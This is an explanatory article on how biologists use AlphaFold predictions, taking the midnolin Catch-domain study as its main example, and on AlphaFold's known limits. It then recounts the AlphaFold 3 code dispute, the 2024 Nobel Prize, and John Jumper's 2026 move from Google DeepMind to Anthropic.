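Jumper's favourite example of how people get from prediction to understanding is a study of midnolin, a human protein that biologists had hardly examined. Cells usually mark unwanted proteins with a tag, ubiquitin, and a large complex called the proteasome destroys them. The proteasome also destroys some untagged proteins, but biologists did not know how. In *The midnolin-proteasome pathway catches proteins for ubiquitination-independent degradation* (2023), Gu, Nardone and colleagues found that midnolin promotes the destruction of many proteins in the cell nucleus, and that making cells produce more midnolin is enough to destroy its targets without the tag.

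To see how midnolin might do this, Gu and colleagues ran AlphaFold on its sequence. AlphaFold confidently predicted three regions: a part resembling ubiquitin, a long helix towards the end of the chain, and a domain formed from two separate stretches that fold together. The predicted structure had none of the features typical of the enzymes that attach ubiquitin. Experiments then showed that the helix connects midnolin to the proteasome, and that the two-part domain, which the researchers named Catch, grips a loose segment of the target protein that can form a strand.

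On Machine Learning Street Talk, Jumper described how researchers tested this grip. They ran AlphaFold on midnolin paired with each of about 500 candidate targets, and in roughly 40 percent of cases it placed a piece of the target between the two halves of the Catch domain. They then removed that piece from about ten of the targets. Nine no longer broke down, and the tenth broke down less than before. The researchers rechecked the prediction for the tenth and saw that AlphaFold had placed two different pieces of it between the halves. Removing both stopped the breakdown completely.

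The finding that midnolin clamps a strand of its target and holds it at the proteasome is short enough to fit on Jumper's index card. The researchers didn't need to know how AlphaFold's layers arrived at the prediction, but they did need a prediction they could look at. A network that output only "binds" or "does not bind" might have been just as reliable, but they couldn't have used it to work out which piece to cut out. AlphaFold is therefore useful to biologists partly because its output is a structure, a kind of evidence they already know how to interpret.

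Other researchers have since used the same approach. *Matrix stiffness induces midnolin-dependent lamin B1 degradation to control myoblast differentiation* (2026) reports an AlphaFold prediction that the Catch domain binds one strand of lamin B1, a protein of the nucleus. Deleting the strand disrupted the binding, while deleting a different part of lamin B1 did not. This only partly supports the prediction, because the strand belongs to a folded domain and removing it may have damaged the whole domain. Predictions also left much of the mechanism unexplained. Nardone, Gao and colleagues (2025) still described it as unclear in *Structural basis for the midnolin-proteasome pathway and its role in suppressing myeloma*, which presents structures of midnolin together with the proteasome.

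### Changing shapes, mutations and confident errors

Some proteins switch between two quite different folds, and AlphaFold 2 is poor at finding the second one. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a 2026 review, describes how Bryant and Noé retrained the network on a version of the PDB without the alternative shapes. The retrained model, CFold, predicted 57 percent of the missing shapes correctly. It succeeded on small or moderate changes, such as one domain turning relative to another, but consistently failed on fold-switching proteins.

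The original AlphaFold 2 predicted some fold switches correctly, but perhaps only because it had memorised the structures in training. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024) checked a set of fold-switching proteins against OpenFold's training list, a close stand-in for AlphaFold 2's, and found all of them there. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, used CFold to test the same suspicion. This limits what anyone can conclude from AlphaFold's success on ordinary proteins, because it generalises well to new sequences but apparently not to a second fold for the same sequence.

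Larger generative models have not solved this either. SimpleFold can produce many different structures for one protein. For proteins that shift when they bind another molecule, its largest version is the best at predicting which residues move, with a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.49 for the smallest. For fold switchers, the correlation falls from 0.39 in the smallest version to 0.29 in the largest.

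Jumper readily admits that AlphaFold 2 is also insensitive to single mutations. Changing one residue barely alters the MSA, so the prediction barely changes, even if the real protein would fall apart. A doctor can use the structure to see where a patient's mutation lies, and perhaps that it touches a binding site, but can't rely on AlphaFold 2 to predict the damage. In Science Friday's *How Alphafold Has Changed Biology Research, 5 Years On* (2025), Jumper said that fast-evolving viral proteins and proteins from obscure organisms are also hard to predict, because they have few known relatives. Many proteins also have floppy regions with no fixed structure to predict.

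AlphaFold 3's use of diffusion led to more hallucinations, meaning predicted structure that isn't there. Jumper said that AlphaFold 2's wrong answers often look stupid, while AlphaFold 3's can look plausible, so users depend more on the confidence measures. He had not seen more people draw bad conclusions from using it, but that was an impression rather than a count, and users are least likely to notice plausible errors.

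### How much faster is biology?

Jumper's estimate of AlphaFold's overall effect is modest. He told the Y Combinator audience and Science Friday that it may have made structural biology 5 or 10 percent faster, and he told Google DeepMind's podcast 10 percent. He offers these figures as guesses, without a calculation. If AlphaFold removed a fraction s of the field's work and left the rest unchanged, the field would run 1/(1 − s) times as fast, so a 10 percent speed-up would mean that AlphaFold removed one-eleventh of the work. This seems plausible, since researchers also have to choose proteins, make them and test what they do.

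Some gains were much larger than the average. Two groups studying fertilisation wanted to know which of about 2,000 proteins on the surface of sperm attaches to the egg. Testing them all in the laboratory would have cost about $200 million, based on Jumper's estimate of the cost per structure. One machine could make all the predictions in two weeks, at his figure of five to ten minutes each. Both groups identified the same protein. When the researchers removed or altered the protein, sperm still reached the egg but did not fertilise it.

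The gain is smaller in drug development. Jumper often points out that a structure costs about $100,000 and a drug about $1 billion, so free structures would save only 0.01 percent of the cost. About 90 percent of drugs fail in clinical trials, often because nobody understood the disease well enough.

AlphaFold's predictions have spread mainly through its database. DeepMind released the code in the summer of 2021 and, about a week later, the database, which began with some 300,000 predicted structures and later grew to more than 200 million. The code convinced specialists, but most biologists were convinced only when they could look up a protein they knew. Google DeepMind's podcast reports more than 3 million users among researchers in 190 countries, and Jumper counts about 35,000 papers that cite AlphaFold.

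These numbers measure how widely biologists use AlphaFold, not how much time it saves them. A structural biologist who trains researchers in Africa told Machine Learning Street Talk that he had tried and failed for four or five years to solve one protein's structure, then did it in two or three months with AlphaFold. But people tell such stories because they are striking, so they don't establish the average time saved. Measuring that would require comparing similar laboratories that did and did not use AlphaFold.

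Jumper's view that AlphaFold has not replaced experiments is better supported. In 2025, four years after the release, experimenters were still adding about 12,000 structures a year to the PDB. Many now combine experiments with AlphaFold predictions. For example, researchers studying a protein that carries cholesterol had only a blurry image from an electron microscope. The AlphaFold prediction fitted the image almost exactly, which confirmed the prediction and gave the researchers the atomic detail they lacked.

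### Joining AlphaFold to language models

At a 2024 symposium, Jumper said he hopes people will come to see AlphaFold as "just one of many" AI systems that mattered for biology (Chemistry World, *AlphaFold developer says AI is just getting started in science*). He told the Y Combinator audience that the most exciting open question is whether AI will transform science in a few narrow places or through very broad systems, and that he expects the latter.

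Part of his reason is that AlphaFold 2 turned out to be more general than its makers intended. They had trained it on single chains and were building a separate system for complexes. Two days after the code came out, the researcher Yoshitaka Moriwaki joined two proteins with a stretch of filler and ran them as one chain. According to Jumper, this method was the best predictor of protein interactions in the world at the time. He concludes that a model has to learn deep facts to become very good at one task, and that people can then use those facts for other things. But the fold-switching results show that a model may also learn less than people would infer from its scores.

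Jumper expects the next step to be merging specialised systems with language models, which can draw on the scientific literature. He said on Google DeepMind's podcast in November 2025 that it is easy to let a language model run AlphaFold as a tool, but hard to build one model that understands three-dimensional structures as well as AlphaFold does and has also learned from everything biologists have written. He said on Science Friday the same month that this could be transformative "in a few years, if we make that technology work".

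In the interview that Machine Learning Street Talk released in June 2026, he described a related obstacle in language models. Developers can make up for some of a model's weaknesses with outside aids, such as notes that it writes and later retrieves. But they have not worked out how to train the resulting ability back into the network so that it no longer needs the aids.

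## After AlphaFold 2: the Nobel Prize, coding work and the move to Anthropic

After AlphaFold 2, Jumper helped supervise AlphaFold 3 and shared a Nobel Prize. In 2026 he began working on language models, which already interested him, when he joined a Google team developing AI that writes software. That June he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude.

### The dispute over AlphaFold 3

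Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that Alphabet, Google's parent, had set up in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. *Nature* published their paper, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, on 8 May 2024. Jumper supervised the work with Hassabis and Isomorphic's Max Jaderberg. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who later followed Jumper to Anthropic, were among the lead authors.

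DeepMind had published AlphaFold 2's code with the paper. For AlphaFold 3 it published only pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps that a computer cannot run, and opened a free web server for non-commercial use. The server at first allowed ten predictions a day and offered only a short list of small molecules. Outsiders therefore could not use compounds of their own choosing to test one of the AlphaFold 3 paper's main claims, that the program could predict how proteins bind drug-like molecules.

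Within days a group of scientists sent an open letter to *Nature*'s editors, which more than 1,000 people eventually signed. They objected that the journal had waived its rules on sharing code, and that other researchers would need months to turn the pseudocode into a working program. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had asked for the code but not received it. The editors answered that private companies fund most of the world's research and development and often publish none of it in journals, so a journal that wants to publish such work must sometimes make exceptions.

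DeepMind withheld the code for commercial reasons. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of science research, said the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery. After the protest, he promised a version for academic use within six months.

DeepMind kept the promise on 11 November 2024, almost exactly six months after the paper. It released the prediction code and offered the weights, the numbers the network had learned in training, to academic researchers who applied for them. The code cannot make predictions without the weights, so DeepMind still controlled who could use the system, and it excluded commercial users. The Chinese company Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had already released their own versions, three to four months after the paper. The letter's estimate of the work involved was therefore about right, but the restrictions had not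 protected Isomorphic from competitors for long.

### What the Nobel Prize honoured

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced the chemistry prize on 9 October 2024, when AlphaFold 3's code was still unavailable. Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the prize for protein structure prediction, which meant AlphaFold 2. The other half went to David Baker for computational protein design. Design is the reverse of prediction, since the researcher chooses a shape and looks for a sequence that will fold into it. Baker's group had come second to AlphaFold 2 at CASP14. The whole prize was worth 11 million Swedish kronor, or about $1.06 million, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind leaders Hassabis and Jumper win Nobel Prize for Chemistry* (2024), so Jumper's quarter was 2.75 million kronor.

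Jumper, born in 1985, was the youngest chemistry laureate in more than 70 years. No more than three people can share a Nobel Prize, and 32 co-authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper received no part of it, so the division of the prize is a poor guide to how much each person contributed.

Jumper was a staff research scientist at DeepMind early in the project and ended as a vice president and engineering fellow, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team*. In between, Chemistry World called him a director in its report on the 2024 symposium for the laureates, where he described good progress in predicting how proteins interact with other molecules. He continued that work after the prize, according to Kahn's *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (2026).

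### From proteins to programming

Early in 2026 Jumper and Adler moved to Code Strike, an internal Google team set up to improve the company's AI coding and catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* attributes this news to the Financial Times. Bloomberg described Jumper as a key member of Google's coding effort, according to Outlook Business' *Google DeepMind loses Nobel winner John Jumper to Anthropic*. Little else is public about what he did there or whether he asked for the assignment. He had some background for it, having created a programming language at D. E. Shaw Research and written his own simulation program at Chicago.

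Google's need is better documented. Former employees told Bloomberg that the company had struggled to sell AI coding tools to businesses. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers blamed delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro, then Google's next major model, on a failure to give coding enough priority. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was protecting its search traffic and competing with OpenAI's chatbot while its rivals worked on coding and on agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in both coding and agents.

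Kohli told the Financial Times that DeepMind's science strategy "has evolved". For nine years, he said, the strategy had been to give every project a concrete goal, a "grand challenge" such as protein folding. DeepMind is now also building Gemini-powered systems to help scientists in many fields and eventually automate parts of their work. Jumper also expects very broad systems to transform science, so his move to a language-model team was not necessarily a turn away from science, although the team was created to catch up with competitors in coding, which is far removed from protein biology.

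### The announcement of 19 June 2026

Jumper announced his departure in a post on X on 19 June, Singh (2026) reported for Reuters in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. He wrote that he had decided to join Anthropic after nearly nine years at DeepMind, and that Hassabis "took a real chance" in letting him lead the AlphaFold team so soon after his doctorate. Jumper planned to take time to recharge before starting. Both companies confirmed the move, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*.

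Hassabis replied publicly that AlphaFold had "changed the world" and had shown what AI could do for science and medicine. He also thanked Jumper for an "extraordinary partnership", as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses another top AI researcher* reports.

The news drew more attention because Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, had announced a day or two earlier that he was going to OpenAI. Google's share price fell more than 5 percent the following Monday, which Kahn attributed to the two departures. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) described them as part of a wider contest for researchers, which had intensified because many developers believed that artificial general intelligence was near.

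Adler and Pritzel went to Anthropic shortly after Jumper, as Nolan confirmed in August (*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). A DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that all three had been "core members" of the company and that their departures had surprised colleagues.

In June, neither Jumper nor Anthropic said what his role would be. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public announcement of his role or of whether he has started work.

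### Explanations for the move

Jumper gave no reason for leaving in his announcement, so the explanations in the press are other people's. Kahn, a journalist who has interviewed him many times, guessed that Jumper must have seen a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic. Kahn thought money was an unlikely motive, because Jumper was already very well paid and had never seemed to care much about it. Investors did, however, expect Anthropic to sell shares to the public within months, which could make early shareholders very rich.

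Kahn also reported a sense that science had become a lower priority at DeepMind than in the years just before ChatGPT. Staff gave Nolan similar accounts. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and then ended up building products for Google. DeepMind had also tightened its publication rules and imposed a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI.

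Hiring figures only partly support this explanation. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information, found that in the year to August 2026 DeepMind was still gaining specialists in machine learning for science, but had a net loss of specialists in language models. Science may still have lost influence or computing time to Gemini, which a count of staff would not detect.

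Anthropic, meanwhile, was investing in biology. In February 2026 it announced partnerships with two American research organisations, the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*). In April it paid $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a start-up with fewer than ten employees, most of whom had done computational biology at the drug company Genentech. They brought expertise in protein design and modelling biological molecules, which is close to Jumper's field. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences division, has said he wants "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life science work to run on Claude. The company also launched Claude Science, a product for biology and drug discovery, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that it intended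 to do more in biology. Kahn had no doubt that hiring Jumper was part of this plan.

The Next Web also pointed to coding, where Anthropic was strong and DeepMind employees and executives worried that Google had no clear product for businesses. Jumper's and Adler's last known assignments at Google were both in coding, so Anthropic might have wanted them for that experience, their knowledge of proteins, or both. Neither side has disclosed Jumper's role, so the biology explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

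People left DeepMind for various reasons, so their accounts do not establish why Jumper left. Employees told Nolan about burnout, frustration at being behind, and colleagues moving to companies that were about to go public. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who also resigned in June, cited Google's contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic, where Jumper went, was the most common destination, taking 25 percent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year Zeki studied.

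### The end of the AlphaFold team

The Financial Times reported on 29 July 2026 that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Over the previous year, DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to Gemini projects, enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs.

DeepMind confirmed the reassignments but disputed that the break-up was sudden. A spokesperson said many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. If so, the team was already dispersing before Jumper joined the coding group, and his departure cannot have caused the break-up. DeepMind also told Engadget that many AlphaFold researchers still worked at Google, DeepMind or Isomorphic.

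Counts of how many AlphaFold authors have left DeepMind differ widely. The Financial Times reported that nearly a quarter of DeepMind's full-time authors on the original AlphaFold papers had left. Zeki counted 13 of 29 authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper, or 45 percent. The two counts cover different groups, and the published paper lists 34 authors, not 29. Zeki may also have counted people who moved to Isomorphic as having left, which would explain part of the gap.

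John Moult, the co-founder of CASP, told Scientific American that the decision was "not surprising". He said DeepMind had chosen protein structure prediction because it offered a clean test of success, and had passed that test. Debora Marks, a Harvard computational biologist whose group pioneered prediction methods that AlphaFold built on, said she would have done "exactly the same", since there was no reason to carry on with finished work.

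Moult said that a "whole string" of problems in structural biology remained, such as predicting changes of shape. He doubted that the break-up would do serious harm, because other groups were now doing the work. They can do so partly because DeepMind published its methods and eventually released AlphaFold 3's code, which the signatories of the 2024 letter had demanded. The public database and the prediction server also remain available.

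According to Scientific American, Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away caused friction inside Google, because it brought the company prestige but little direct revenue. On 5 August, a week after the report on the team, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had helped conceive the AlphaFold project, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis told staff he would spend more time at Isomorphic.
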